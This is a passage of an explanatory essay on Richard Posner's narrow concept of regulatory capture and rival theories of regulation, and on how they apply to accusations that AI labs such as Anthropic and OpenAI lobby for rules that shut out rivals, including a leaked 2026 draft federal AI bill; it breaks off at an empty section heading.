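# Richard Posner's critique of regulatory capture and how it applies to claims about AI lab lobbying

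## The theories of regulation that Posner reviewed

Regulatory capture is the idea that a government agency can end up serving the firms it exists to regulate. People have used it to explain why an American airline regulator kept new airlines out for decades, why financial supervisors missed bad loans before the 2008 financial crisis, and why energy officials overlooked the risk of a huge oil spill. Critics now accuse AI companies of capture, either by seeking rules that shut out rivals or by weakening or blocking rules. Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, reviewed the history of the idea in a short chapter, *The Concept of Regulatory Capture* (2014), where he defined the term narrowly and suggested that scholars might retire it. The chapter predates the debate over AI lobbying, so it doesn't give his view of AI, and applying his definitions to that debate extends them.

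Posner worked at the Federal Trade Commission from 1963 to 1965, joined the University of Chicago's law faculty in 1969 and became a federal appeals judge in 1981, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Posner, Richard Allen*. His 1973 book *Economic Analysis of Law* helped establish the law and economics movement, which uses economic reasoning to explain and judge legal rules. He died in November 2026, and colleagues paid tribute to him in the University of Chicago Law School's *The Many Sides of Richard Posner* (2026).

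Posner's chapter appeared in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014), which came out in 2013 with a 2014 copyright date. Carpenter and Moss, who edited the volume, complained that accusations of capture had multiplied after the financial crisis without a similar increase in solid evidence. They wanted to establish what capture is, where it happens and what limits it, so that reformers would have options other than abolishing the regulation. Posner's eight-page chapter is second in the opening section, "Failures of Capture Scholarship", between William Novak's history of special-interest influence and Daniel Carpenter's chapter on detecting and measuring capture.

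### The ageing commission

For much of the twentieth century, most economists held some version of public interest theory, the view that governments regulate to correct market failures on the public's behalf. Filippo Lancieri and Luigi Zingales describe that consensus in ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, a 2021 collection of essays. Political scientists began to doubt the theory before economists did, because they watched what agencies did after the enthusiasm behind their founding had passed.

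In a 1955 book on independent commissions, Marver Bernstein proposed that they have a life cycle with four phases: gestation, youth, a maturity in which the commission loses vitality, and an old age of "debility and decline". Posner thought the metaphor misleading because it suggests that commissions decay from within, as people do when they age. On Posner's reading, the process Bernstein describes is a takeover by the regulated industry.

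The idea that regulators change as they age predates Bernstein. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal railroad regulator. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, though its supervision was almost entirely nominal, and that it would lean further toward the railroads' view as it grew older. Carpenter and Moss say the letter inspired Bernstein, but they sensibly caution that it is a prediction by one man with a stake in the matter, not evidence that the commission went on to behave as he expected.

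The life cycle theory also did not explain why the industry, rather than its customers or the voters, should win the agency over.

### Regulation as something an industry buys

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler explained how regulation arises by treating it as a good that organised groups demand and politicians supply. This approach became known as the economic theory of regulation.

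Politicians can sell the use of the state's power to coerce. A state can take money through taxes and forbid people to trade, which no firm can lawfully do for itself. An industry may want that power used for four purposes: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that hurt substitutes and help complements, and price-fixing. In Stigler's example of the third, butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine and encourage bread. Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to seek control of entry. Cash subsidies attract new firms, which then share the money. An entry barrier, meaning a cost or legal requirement that new firms must meet, keeps the gains with the incumbents, the firms already in the market. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not admitted any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Quotas on imported oil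 cost American consumers $5 billion a year or more. Stigler reckoned that half that sum in cash would have been worth as much to the industry, except that existing refiners would have had to split it with every new one.

A democracy agrees to such bargains, even though the losers far outnumber the winners, because each loser loses very little. The astronomer and economist Simon Newcomb gave an example in 1885, which the economist Gary Becker quoted in his online exchange with Posner, *Capture Theory and the Financial Crisis* (2011). In his example, a policy that takes one cent a year from each inhabitant brings in $500,000 a year, which implies a population of 50 million. Nobody will give up an afternoon to defend one cent, but the people who receive the $500,000 can spend a fraction of it on appeals and campaigns, until every politician hears what seems to be unanimous public opinion in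 favour of the policy.

Stigler added that some features of voting deepen the imbalance. Voters choose rarely, and they pick a representative who will decide hundreds of questions, most of them remote from their own lives, whereas someone buying a plane ticket decides only about air travel, at a moment when it matters to them. Learning about oil quotas takes a voter time and will almost certainly not change the election result.

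In return, the industry provides the two things a political party needs, votes and resources such as campaign contributions, help with fund-raising or jobs for party workers. A legislator who turns down ten large industries gives ten well-funded groups a reason to seek a more compliant successor, while the public he protected will scarcely notice. Even so, Stigler did not think that an industry gets everything it wants. Politics gives small firms more weight than the market does. Under the oil quotas, for example, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 per cent of their daily input, and the largest only 3.8 per cent.

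Stigler's main test concerned limits on the size and weight of trucks, which every American state had by the early 1930s. Railroads had an interest in tight limits, mainly where they carried freight over short distances, because trucks could take that traffic from them. Farmers who owned trucks wanted loose limits. Stigler therefore expected states with many farm trucks, long average rail hauls and good roads to allow heavier trucks, and the state data matched this expectation. The three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits on four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

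A legislature that cared only about the public could have produced much the same pattern. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, discuss Carpenter's objection that thinly populated states have long rail hauls, and that heavy trucks endanger fewer people there. But Stigler also reports that Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served one railroad station and only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more, and so competed with the trains. It is hard to think of a safety reason for that difference. Still, two states are limited evidence for a general theory. Stigler's second test used the dates at which states began to license barbers, architects and other occupations, and he himself called its results not robust.

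Carrigan and Coglianese point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. It fits his theory badly. He held that industries generally acquire regulation, and that it operates mainly for their benefit from the start. He compared blaming the ICC for favouring railroads to blaming a grocery chain for selling groceries. An agency that does what its legislature wanted has not been captured, and Posner's later definition excludes such cases.

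### Posner's verdict in 1974

In *Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974), published three years after Stigler's paper, Posner compared the rival theories and found serious fault with all of them. He already thought "capture" was a poor term that would have to do for now.

Posner argued that the original public interest theory assumed that markets left alone are fragile and that regulating them costs almost nothing. If the theory were right, regulation would be concentrated in industries with a monopoly problem or large side effects on outsiders. About fifteen years of research had found no such pattern. Airlines, trucking, taxis, stockbroking and ocean shipping were all heavily regulated, but few serious students of the airline industry thought the government needed to control its prices and entry.

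Posner doubted that the theory could be defended by saying that the aims were good and the agencies incompetent. Industries had often asked for the results that critics called failures. Railroads supported the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which restricted price discrimination, because selective discounts were undermining their cartels. The telephone company AT&T pressed for state regulation to end competition. He conceded that this evidence was not decisive, since other groups had backed the same laws. He also saw no reason why agencies should be worse run than firms. Agency staff want promotion or a good private job afterwards, and agency heads must ask the legislature for money every year.

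Posner was more sympathetic to a version of public interest theory that starts from the legislature's workload. On this account, lawmaking requires bargaining among many people, and adding members only slows it down, so a busy legislature delegates more and supervises less. It sets up an agency while it is paying attention to a problem, then turns to other problems. This explains an agency's life cycle without assuming that an industry takes it over, although Posner doubted that evidence could distinguish this explanation from some versions of capture theory. His more basic objection was that no form of public interest theory explained how a perception of what is good for the public becomes a statute.

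Posner quickly dismissed one private-interest theory, the Marxist and muckraking view that big business controls regulation because it controls everything. He pointed out that dairy farmers, barbers, pharmacists and trade unions had also obtained protective rules.

Posner denied that the view of Bernstein and other political scientists, that industries gradually come to dominate their agencies, amounted to a theory. He argued that agencies and firms mostly bargain, so it is wrong to describe their relationship as a conquest. The view also doesn't explain why only the regulated firms should prevail when their customers have a stake in the outcome too. Finally, he argued that an industry strong enough to take over an agency should also have been strong enough to prevent its creation or to obtain a friendly one from the start.

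Posner also argued that capture theory did not fit the history of regulation. The ICC's development was the reverse of what the theory predicted, since the agency began by supporting the railroads' cartels and only later gained the power to set maximum rates. It also regulated railroads, truckers and barge lines, whose interests conflicted, and the theory could not predict which of them it would favour. Other agencies often served groups of customers at the expense of the firms they regulated. Posner complained that political scientists attributed such exceptions to public opinion or the personality of legislators, which made the theory compatible with any fact and left it explaining very little.

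The economic theory did better on these points. It did not assume that legislatures start out serving the public interest, it allowed any organised group to be the buyer, and outcomes that supply and demand could not explain would count against it. It could also explain why farmers, unions and the professions had won a great deal of protection, even though small groups find it easier to campaign for favourable laws. Each member of a group benefits from such a law whether or not he helped to pay for the campaign, and small groups overcome this free-rider problem more easily. Posner's explanation was that small groups also find it easier to run a private cartel, for the same reason, so a handful of firms can often manage without the state. Thousands of farmers cannot fix prices privately, so they want regulation more, and they have votes to offer for it.

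Posner then criticised the theory he preferred. Extra members bring a group more votes but make it harder to organise, and nobody could say at what size the difficulty outweighs the votes, so the theory was compatible with almost any outcome. The car industry, with few firms and many employees, seemed ideally placed to succeed politically, but it had failed to prevent safety and emission rules.

The evidence for the economic theory was weaker than its reputation suggested. Most case studies showed only that some interest group had influenced some policy, which every interest-group theory would predict. Posner knew of three studies that tested the economic theory in particular, and only Stigler's work on trucks clearly supported it. The research was also unsystematic, because scholars had mostly picked industries that seemed at first glance to fit the theory. They had not taken a random sample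 of economic legislation from, say, a ten-year period and asked how much of it the theory explained. They had not studied industries that sought favourable regulation and failed, and they had largely ignored the new consumer and pollution laws, which no interest group had obviously sought. Posner concluded that neither public interest theory nor the economic theory yet had substantial empirical support. He expected the economic theory to prove right eventually, because economics had already helped explain other behaviour outside markets. Forty years later, Carpenter and Moss still complained that researchers set out to confirm the theory and seldom looked for its limits.

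### Several groups in competition

Stigler's political market resembled an auction with one winner, who gains the right to tax everyone else. Sam Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, put the auction into equations and found that the winner must leave something on the table. His regulator wants the largest possible majority, M:

M = n × f − (N − n) × h

Here N is the number of voters and n the number who benefit from the regulation. The probability that a beneficiary supports the regulator is f, and the probability that anyone else opposes him is h. Larger favours raise both probabilities. In an invented example, ten of a hundred voters benefit, each supports the regulator with a probability of 80 per cent, and each of the other ninety opposes him with a probability of 5 per cent. The majority is 8 − 4.5, or 3.5 votes. If a higher regulated price raises the probability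 of support to 85 per cent and that of opposition to 7 per cent, the majority falls to 8.5 − 6.3, or 2.2 votes, so the regulator has set the price too high to maximise his majority.

The regulator does best where the support gained from one more dollar of favours equals the opposition it provokes. In Peltzman's model, the price at that point is always lower than the one that would extract the most from consumers. Even an industry with no competitor for the regulator's favour would therefore get less than it could from a perfectly run private cartel. The regulator can also divide the groups, by granting some customers a low price or taxing some producers, wherever this reduces opposition. Regulation then serves a mixture of interests, as Stigler had concluded at the same time.

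In 1983, Becker extended the idea of competition between interest groups with a model in which what each group obtains depends on how effectively it applies political pressure compared with the others. When a subsidy costs taxpayers much more than it brings its recipients, taxpayers have more reason to resist it and recipients have less reason to push for it, which makes very wasteful favours harder to sustain.

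Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, in a 1993 book on procurement and regulation, separated the agency from the legislature, which Stigler had hardly done. In their model, the agency can learn more about a firm's costs than the legislature knows, and the firm can reward the agency for keeping quiet. A legislature that foresees this can write rules that make the agency's silence worth less to the firm, at some loss of efficiency. Their model comes closest of all these to capture in Posner's narrow sense, because the legislature has a purpose of its own and the agency may act against it.

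The greater realism made the theory harder to test, a problem that Posner's 1974 complaints already suggest. When several groups compete, an industry's loss doesn't refute the theory, and its win is weaker evidence for it. Who gained from a rule is therefore weak evidence of who caused it.

Looking back on the debate in his essay for ProMarket, Peltzman thought the theory had held up best as an account of existing agencies, where the industry's interest always gets a hearing. He thought it had done badly at explaining why agencies are created. Industries resisted the consumer reforms of the Progressive Era, the labour reforms of the New Deal and the social regulation of the 1970s, but played a large part in running them once they were in place.

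Deregulation could be just as hard to predict. Peltzman worked on a plan to open trucking and railroads to more competition while on the staff of President Nixon's Council of Economic Advisers in 1970–71. The plan died when Gerald Ford, then Republican leader in the House, warned that most members had truckers and a local branch of the truckers' union in their districts. Ford revived it as president in 1975, and within five years Congress had enacted every item in it. Peltzman attributed the reversal to inflation, which had made falling prices in a major industry politically valuable, and to the failed Penn Central railroad, which was costing Congress billions of dollars.

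## Deciding whether a claim is about capture, and what would prove it

### The agency or the legislature

In his 2013 chapter, Posner defined capture as "the subversion of regulatory agencies by the firms they regulate". He distinguished it from regulation that the legislature itself meant to serve the firms' private interests, for instance by protecting them from new competitors. He wrote that capture implies a conflict in which the firms have defeated the agency and made it their vassal.

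Whether an accusation of capture is right therefore depends first on what the legislature wanted. Suppose a law makes new airlines prove that a route needs them. If legislators wrote it to protect the existing airlines, an agency that turns applicants away is doing what they intended. The law may be bad, but it is interest-group legislation, and the complaint belongs with the legislators and whoever lobbied them. If legislators instead wrote it to keep out unsafe operators, and the existing airlines then got the agency to use it against safe operators, the airlines have captured the agency.

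This test avoids a problem with the usual definition of capture as policy bent away from the public interest and toward an industry. *Corralling Capture* (Engstrom, 2013) points out that this definition depends on knowing what regulation in the public interest would have looked like, and that people can present almost any policy as serving the public. Legislative intent is easier to check. Courts already assess whether agencies' decisions follow it, as an essay in ProMarket notes.

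Deciding whether a claim is about capture is still not easy, because legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons. The railroads, for example, were only one of the groups behind the Interstate Commerce Act. Some agencies may also fit neither description. Weingast (1978) compared two models against the budgets that Congress gave several agencies. In one model, an agency comes to serve its industry as it ages, and in the other, Congress designs it as a cartel. His tentative results ruled out both, because groups other than the producers also had influence.

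Many writers ignore the distinction. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a paper on AI law, defines capture as a process in which industries come to dominate agencies or legislative bodies, and then quotes Stigler in support. Posner's definition would cover only the domination of agencies, and Stigler was mostly describing regulation designed to serve industries.

### The proposal to retire the word

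Posner also had a historical reason for doubting that the term was still useful. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Philip Wallach's review of the volume, reports that Posner thought the first capture theorists had faced a different kind of agency. Those older agencies could credibly be seen as cartels that the government ran for an industry. From the 1970s, agencies organised around a subject, such as the Environmental Protection Agency and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, became prominent. People mostly argue about how strict these agencies should be, and much less about whether their rules secretly protect incumbents. Posner therefore wondered whether "perhaps in the interest of clarity the term regulatory capture should be retired".

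In *Conclusion*, the volume's last chapter, Moss and Carpenter describe Posner's view more strongly, as the claim that the word "capture" is no longer meaningful or relevant. They say he argued that firms once tried to gain control of regulation to use it against competitors, but now try to weaken it because complying with it is expensive.

That argument does not follow from his 2013 definition alone. If a chemical company gets an environmental agency to stop enforcing a clean-water law, it has subverted the agency, even though it wanted lower costs and had no interest in keeping out rivals. The argument works better with the definition Posner used two years earlier, in his online exchange with Gary Becker, where he described capture as the transformation of an agency into "an anticompetitive tool of the regulated industry". A lax environmental agency does not fit that description. The 2013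 definition requires only that firms have turned the agency against its purpose, so someone who adopts it has less reason to give up the word "capture".

The exchange concerned Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, private companies that Congress chartered to promote home ownership by buying or guaranteeing mortgages. By 2008 they held or guaranteed about half of a $12 trillion market, and the government took them over that September. Becker argued that they had captured their regulators. He drew on a book by Gretchen Morgenson and Joshua Rosner to describe how Fannie Mae's executives courted members of Congress, Federal Reserve officials, the Treasury and prominent economists. When the Congressional Budget Office wrote a critical report on the risk to taxpayers, the companies pressed its head, June O'Neill, to suppress it. She refused, and several members of the House attacked her when she defended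 the report in testimony.

Becker had accused the two companies of capturing the agencies that oversaw them. Posner replied that the companies were not regulatory agencies, which misses the point. His better reply was that investors expected the government to stand behind the companies' debts, which let the companies borrow cheaply and channel money into housing, "just as Congress wanted". He conceded that the political help they received was unseemly and perhaps corrupt, but he did not think it was the basic problem.

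Much of Becker's evidence is about Congress. A congressman who defends Fannie Mae may be serving a private interest, but he isn't an agency that a company has turned against the law. To show capture in Posner's sense, Becker would have needed to distinguish the officials who had a legal duty to limit the companies' risks, and show that they failed to do so because of the companies. His claim that such agencies "ended up as advocates" points toward capture but doesn't prove it.

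### Three things to prove

Carpenter and Moss agreed with Posner about how regulation had changed, but they kept the word "capture" because they preferred a broader definition. In their introduction, they define it as regulation, "in law or application", that an industry by its own intent and action repeatedly directs away from the public interest and toward its own interest. The words "in law" mean that an industry can capture a statute, which Posner had excluded, as well as an agency.

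The editors paired this broad definition with demanding standards of evidence. Someone who alleges capture should first give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong. The editors do not say which account to use, but it might rest on what voters and their representatives have repeatedly chosen, or on a cost-benefit analysis. Next, the accuser should show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's. Finally, the accuser should show that the industry sought this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

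The last requirement rules out much earlier work. Stigler had proposed inferring a regulation's purpose from its effects, but every regulation moves money from some people to others, so, as the economist Roger Noll observed, anyone who looks for winners will find them. Carpenter and Moss give the example of a federal standard for cotton dust in textile mills. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes to the standard once they had complied, and he presumed that they now valued it as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, the many obstacles to changing American law, or public support for the standard would explain the firms' silence equally well, and they insist that a motive is not enough to show capture.

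All three proofs are harder than they look, as Cary Coglianese explains in *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* in The Regulatory Review. Anyone can observe lobbying, but proving that it influenced a regulator requires knowing what the regulator would have done without it, which nobody can observe. Benefits to industry are ambiguous too. If lobbying cuts the cost of a rule from tens of billions of dollars to a few billion, the industry has gained from the lobbying but is still worse off than with no rule. The public may have gained as well, if the original proposal would have cost far more than it was worth.

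James Kwak's chapter in the same volume describes "cultural capture", which is a hard case for the requirement of intent. Regulators come to favour an industry because they identify with its people, defer to their status or know them personally, and they may sincerely believe they are serving the public. Carpenter and Moss accept that this can happen but ask for the same evidence, including proof that firms deliberately set out to shape opinion for their own benefit. They are right to, because without that evidence, as Engstrom objects, this kind of capture is hard to tell apart from some arguments winning in the ordinary marketplace of ideas.

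### Weakened rules and degrees of harm

Stigler and his followers worried about industries that obtained regulation. Carpenter and Moss think it is now more common for industries to weaken regulation, which they call corrosive capture. It occurs when organised firms make regulation less robust than the legislation intended, or than the public interest would recommend. The first standard is close to Posner's, while the second also covers a legislature that weakens its own law.

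The editors' plausible examples of capture include rulings by two federal banking agencies in the 1990s and early 2000s that state mortgage laws did not apply to federal thrifts and national banks. The agencies put little in place of those laws. The editors say deregulation by elected politicians is less likely to count as capture than deregulation an agency starts on its own, because voters can be said to have approved what the politicians did.

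The definitions of Posner and of Carpenter and Moss give different answers in some simple invented cases:

| What happens | Posner (2013) | Carpenter and Moss |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents lobby a legislature into passing an entry barrier that harms the public | Not capture | Capture |
| Firms pressure an agency into not enforcing a law that protects the public | Capture | Corrosive capture |
| An agency enforces a law less because the president and the voters want it to | Not capture | Not capture |
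| Firms pressure an agency into ignoring a harmful law, and the public gains | Capture | Not capture |

The editors also classify capture by how much damage it does. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, and C the loss that capture causes. Let η be the smallest net benefit that would justify regulating. Capture is weak if B − K − C is at least η, because the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if B − K − C is below η.

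Suppose that η is zero and that a regulation has benefits of $100 million and costs of $60 million. Capture stays weak until it destroys more than $40 million of value. If the costs are $95 million, a loss of $10 million is enough to make capture strong. An industry with modest influence can therefore strongly capture a marginal rule, while one with great influence may only weakly capture a very valuable rule.

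Weak capture calls for repairs to the agency, while strong capture justifies abolishing or replacing the regulation. Where the capture is corrosive, replacement makes more sense, since abolition would give the firms what they wanted. France replaced its medicines regulator after the scandal over the drug Mediator. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. Engstrom thinks the evidence for any capture through material interests is thin, since large, loosely organised groups often win and concentrated industries sometimes lose badly.

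### Airlines and oil rigs

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which Becker called a famous illustration of capture, is also the American case that Carpenter and Moss think comes closest to meeting their three standards. The public interest here is easy to describe. Travellers gain when new airlines can compete for their custom, a claim that evidence could prove wrong. The Board's refusal to admit new airlines, which by Becker's account lasted until 1978, plainly conflicted with that interest. Many new airlines entered after deregulation, and some old ones, including Pan Am and Eastern, could not adjust and closed.

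The airlines' part in this is hard to prove. At Senate hearings in 1975 Donald Baker, a Justice Department antitrust official, blamed the Board for how it had used its discretion, and said that regulatory agencies had generally been "influenced heavily by the people they were supposed to regulate". Baker wanted the law changed and was giving his opinion of agencies in general, so his statement does not show that particular airlines caused particular refusals. The editors conclude that proof of the industry's action and intent "remains elusive". Historians would need evidence that the Board turned applicants away because incumbents pressed it to, and not because its members sincerely feared that competition would ruin the airlines.

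Under Posner's definition, the best-known example of capture, the Civil Aeronautics Board, might instead be an example of interest-group legislation. If Congress created the Board to shelter the existing airlines, the Board did what Congress wanted for almost forty years and nobody captured it.

Archival research can settle such questions, and sometimes it refutes the claim of capture. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission declined to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, and later scholars attributed this to incumbent stations that wanted to keep competitors out. David Moss and Jonathan Decker checked the record and found that broadcasters were divided. Some were the strongest supporters of expansion, while radio engineers, set manufacturers and amateurs opposed it for their own reasons.

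The Minerals Management Service looked like a much easier case. This Interior Department agency leased offshore tracts to oil companies, collected the royalties and regulated the drilling. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig caught fire in the Gulf of Mexico, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped. Official investigations had already found agency staff taking gifts from oil companies, and using drugs and having sex with the companies' employees. Downsizing Government's *MMS Captured by Industry* (2010) repeated the common charge that officials saw themselves as the industry's partners and let it write many of the rules. *Captured by Disaster?* (Carrigan 2014) conceded that at first glance this was perhaps the clearest case of capture in recent history.

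*Structured to Fail?*, Carrigan's (2012) doctoral thesis, examines the agency's record in detail and points out that the worst misconduct mainly involved a programme that collected royalties. The people who regulated drilling worked in a different group, with different skills, separate offices and few shared computer systems. The scandals are therefore poor evidence about why safety regulation was weak.

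There was other evidence against the drilling regulators. Some staff scientists told reporters that managers routinely overruled their warnings about environmental risk. In 1991 the agency began discussing with the industry whether operators should have formal safety management systems, but the resulting standard stayed voluntary until after the spill. Carrigan attributes the agency's cooperative approach largely to the elected officials above it. From the mid-1990s, presidents, Congress and much of the public wanted more domestic oil, and the agency's instructions, budgets and oversight hearings reflected this.

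He does not claim that the agency regulated well. Offshore spills were at historically low levels until 2010, but he warns that such figures are weak evidence about rare disasters. He also does not rule out that officials had leanings of their own. His findings weaken the third proof in particular. When elected politicians and voters push an agency in the same direction as the industry, lax regulation alone does not show that the industry was responsible.

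### When the industry goes to Congress

Carrigan's explanation leaves open where the politicians got their preferences. If oil companies had lobbied Congress and the White House for faster drilling, the agency could have served the industry by doing what elected officials wanted. Posner's definition would not count this as capture, which is the main objection to it. An industry strong enough to write the statute would never need to capture the agency, so the most powerful industries would be the least likely to be accused of capture.

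Two articles from the Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank that favours stronger regulation, describe how this can work. *Old and New Capture* argues that even committed regulators may fail, because Congress, presidents and the courts have imposed dozens of procedural requirements on them over thirty years. *Shining Light on Regulatory Capture* adds that opponents of regulation persuade their political allies to underfund agencies, and it cites the Minerals Management Service. Engstrom argues that the conditions that help an industry influence an agency, such as a poorly organised public whose members each have little at stake, also help it in legislatures and courts. He asks, for example, why members from Iowa tend to end up on the agriculture committees.

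The objection is correct about where power lies, but calling every use of that power capture doesn't supply the missing evidence. Carrigan found that Congress favoured the royalty collectors over the drilling regulators in its budgets, although the collectors performed worse. Congress had paid little critical attention to the drilling side. That pattern could leave a safety regulator short of money without any oil company asking for it. Procedures are equally ambiguous as evidence of capture. The Center for Progressive Reform counts White House review of new rules among the burdens that make agencies ineffective, while Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz, in the Carpenter and Moss volume, recommend more of it as a defence against capture.

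Posner's distinction also leaves room to examine what industries obtain from legislatures, which was the main subject of the economic theory he preferred in 1974. People may wrongly take "this is not capture" to mean that the industry did nothing wrong. The distinction also matters for choosing a remedy. Stricter ethics rules or more independent experts may help an agency that firms have subverted, but they won't fix a statute designed to protect incumbents, because a more honest agency would only enforce it more faithfully.

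In the 2000s, the tobacco company Philip Morris lobbied for regulation by the Food and Drug Administration, and Congress passed a tobacco law in 2009. Whether this was capture depends on the definition. Wallach thinks it is easy to tell a story in which the company mainly wanted to hinder upstart competitors. Even if that were true, Posner would not call the result capture, because the company lobbied Congress. Carpenter and Moss could call it capture only if the law left the public worse off than a better policy would have, and the company's lobbying helped cause the difference. Evidence that the law protected Philip Morris would not be enough to show this, because the law could also have reduced smoking.

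### What a loose charge can achieve

Wallach is unusual in defending the careless version of the theory for its results. He relies on Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk's 1985 history of deregulation, in which talk of capture gave politicians as different as Ted Kennedy and Ronald Reagan a common reason to open protected industries to competition. The heads of the commissions accused of capture came to accept the criticism and began the reforms themselves. Congress followed, and the industries put up surprisingly little resistance. Many more people could then afford to fly, and trucking rates fell.

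We can't be sure how much of this the theory achieved, since Peltzman credited inflation and a bankrupt railroad with reviving the same trucking reforms. But Wallach's example shows that a poorly supported accusation can still lead to good policy. In this case it did because the critics were right that entry controls and fixed prices hurt customers, which was true whether the airlines had captured the Board, Congress had designed it to serve them, or its members had misunderstood competition.

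Wallach acknowledges that the same looseness can serve a bad policy equally well. Someone who calls an agency captured no longer has to explain why its policy is wrong, and can dismiss the policy's defenders as tools of the industry. Groups that lose a policy dispute have the most reason to do this. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, used data on 41 Food and Drug Administration regulations and guidance documents to argue that groups that fail to get their way are more inclined than the winners to call the process captured. Wallach would rather critics attacked policies on their merits. The case for airline deregulation, for example, could have rested entirely on fares and market entry.

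## Judging the claim that AI labs seek rules to keep out rivals

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. He said he did not want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects. But such an agency would have had the kind of power that the Civil Aeronautics Board used against new airlines. Since then, critics have suspected the leading AI labs of wanting protection from rivals.

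In October 2025 David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for state laws that he thought were hurting start-ups. Two months earlier, Thomas Metcalf had made a more general case in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025). He observed that researchers, politicians and the public all support safety rules for AI, and warned that powerful organisations could use such rules "to unjustly enrich themselves".

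The columnist Erick Erickson explained how this might work in The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026). An audit is a fixed cost that a large company can easily absorb but a start-up cannot. Legal liability grows with what a product does, so it would cost Anthropic more. Erickson noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress for audits but did not mention liability. He also expected the experts advising any new agency to come from non-profits that Anthropic's investors fund, and METR, a group that evaluates AI models, to do the inspecting. On this account, the public gets rules it wanted, but only incumbents can afford to comply, and people close to the incumbents judge compliance.

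The people who accuse the labs of this have little else in common. Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the software company Palantir, said he was proud to be an investor in Anthropic but warned of "an oligopoly that controls all of our policy", according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). Timothy Noah, in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (2026), thought Trump was foolish to deny that AI needs regulation, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

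### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court.

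Independent evaluators would register with the department and check the labs' models. A lab could pay its own evaluator, provided the fee did not depend on the result, and the evaluator would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The bill would override state laws on frontier AI, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but not state laws on child safety or civil rights. It would apply to "frontier developers", the companies that build the most capable models, so its effect on newcomers depends heavily on which companies it counts as frontier developers.

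The licence Altman proposed would have been a much higher barrier, because a developer would have had to wait for permission, as airlines once did. Under Anthropic's draft, a developer would have to submit to evaluation but could release its model unless the government won in court.

The loudest critics of the draft complained that it required too little of the labs. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared it with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Unlike that bill, Anthropic's draft sets no standards or licensing requirements for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". If he is right, the audits would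 do little for safety, but they would also do little to exclude start-ups. A lab trying to burden small rivals would have had more reason to support the FRONTIER Act.

Anthropic has said it will revise the draft. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that policymakers had wanted to see the company's ideas as a bill and that it had shared the text with a few congressional offices. He promised to narrow the part that overrides state law and said it was probably time to reconsider the risk thresholds. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), Amodei said on 7 December that he had never read the text and did not consider it a full bill. He conceded that his staff had gone beyond their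 task, but said that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed and that he would join the lobbying in person.

### No agency to subvert

Posner's definition of capture requires an agency that firms have turned against its legislature's purpose. Erickson starts from nearly the same idea, that a company that cannot repeal a law takes control of the people who enforce it. But his evidence is mostly about a law that Congress has not passed. If Congress enacted Anthropic's draft to protect Anthropic, the result would be interest-group legislation rather than capture. The federal body that now tests AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, relies on labs to submit them voluntarily (ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026), so a lab could not easily use it to shut out a rival.

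The draft would also give the Commerce Department little discretion that anyone could misuse. Hashim objects that the department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, and that courts would owe its judgement no deference. These are serious weaknesses in a safety law, but they would also make it hard for the department to behave like the Civil Aeronautics Board. The department would still choose which models to take to court. It would be captured in Posner's sense if, in a hypothetical case, it pursued a start-up's model and ignored an equally dangerous one from Anthropic because Anthropic had pressed it to.

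A lab that lobbies Congress for a costly audit rule is doing what Stigler's theory predicts. If the rule mainly protects the lab, it leaves newcomers and customers worse off, so calling it interest-group legislation does not clear the lab of wrongdoing.

Stigler's prediction is not evidence against the labs either. It applies to every industry, including those whose safety rules are worth having, so we cannot use it to judge whether a particular AI bill is really a barrier to rivals. It also does not show which companies would win, because Meta, which releases open models that anyone can download, and the investors who back start-ups also have money and political allies.

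### How high the barrier would be

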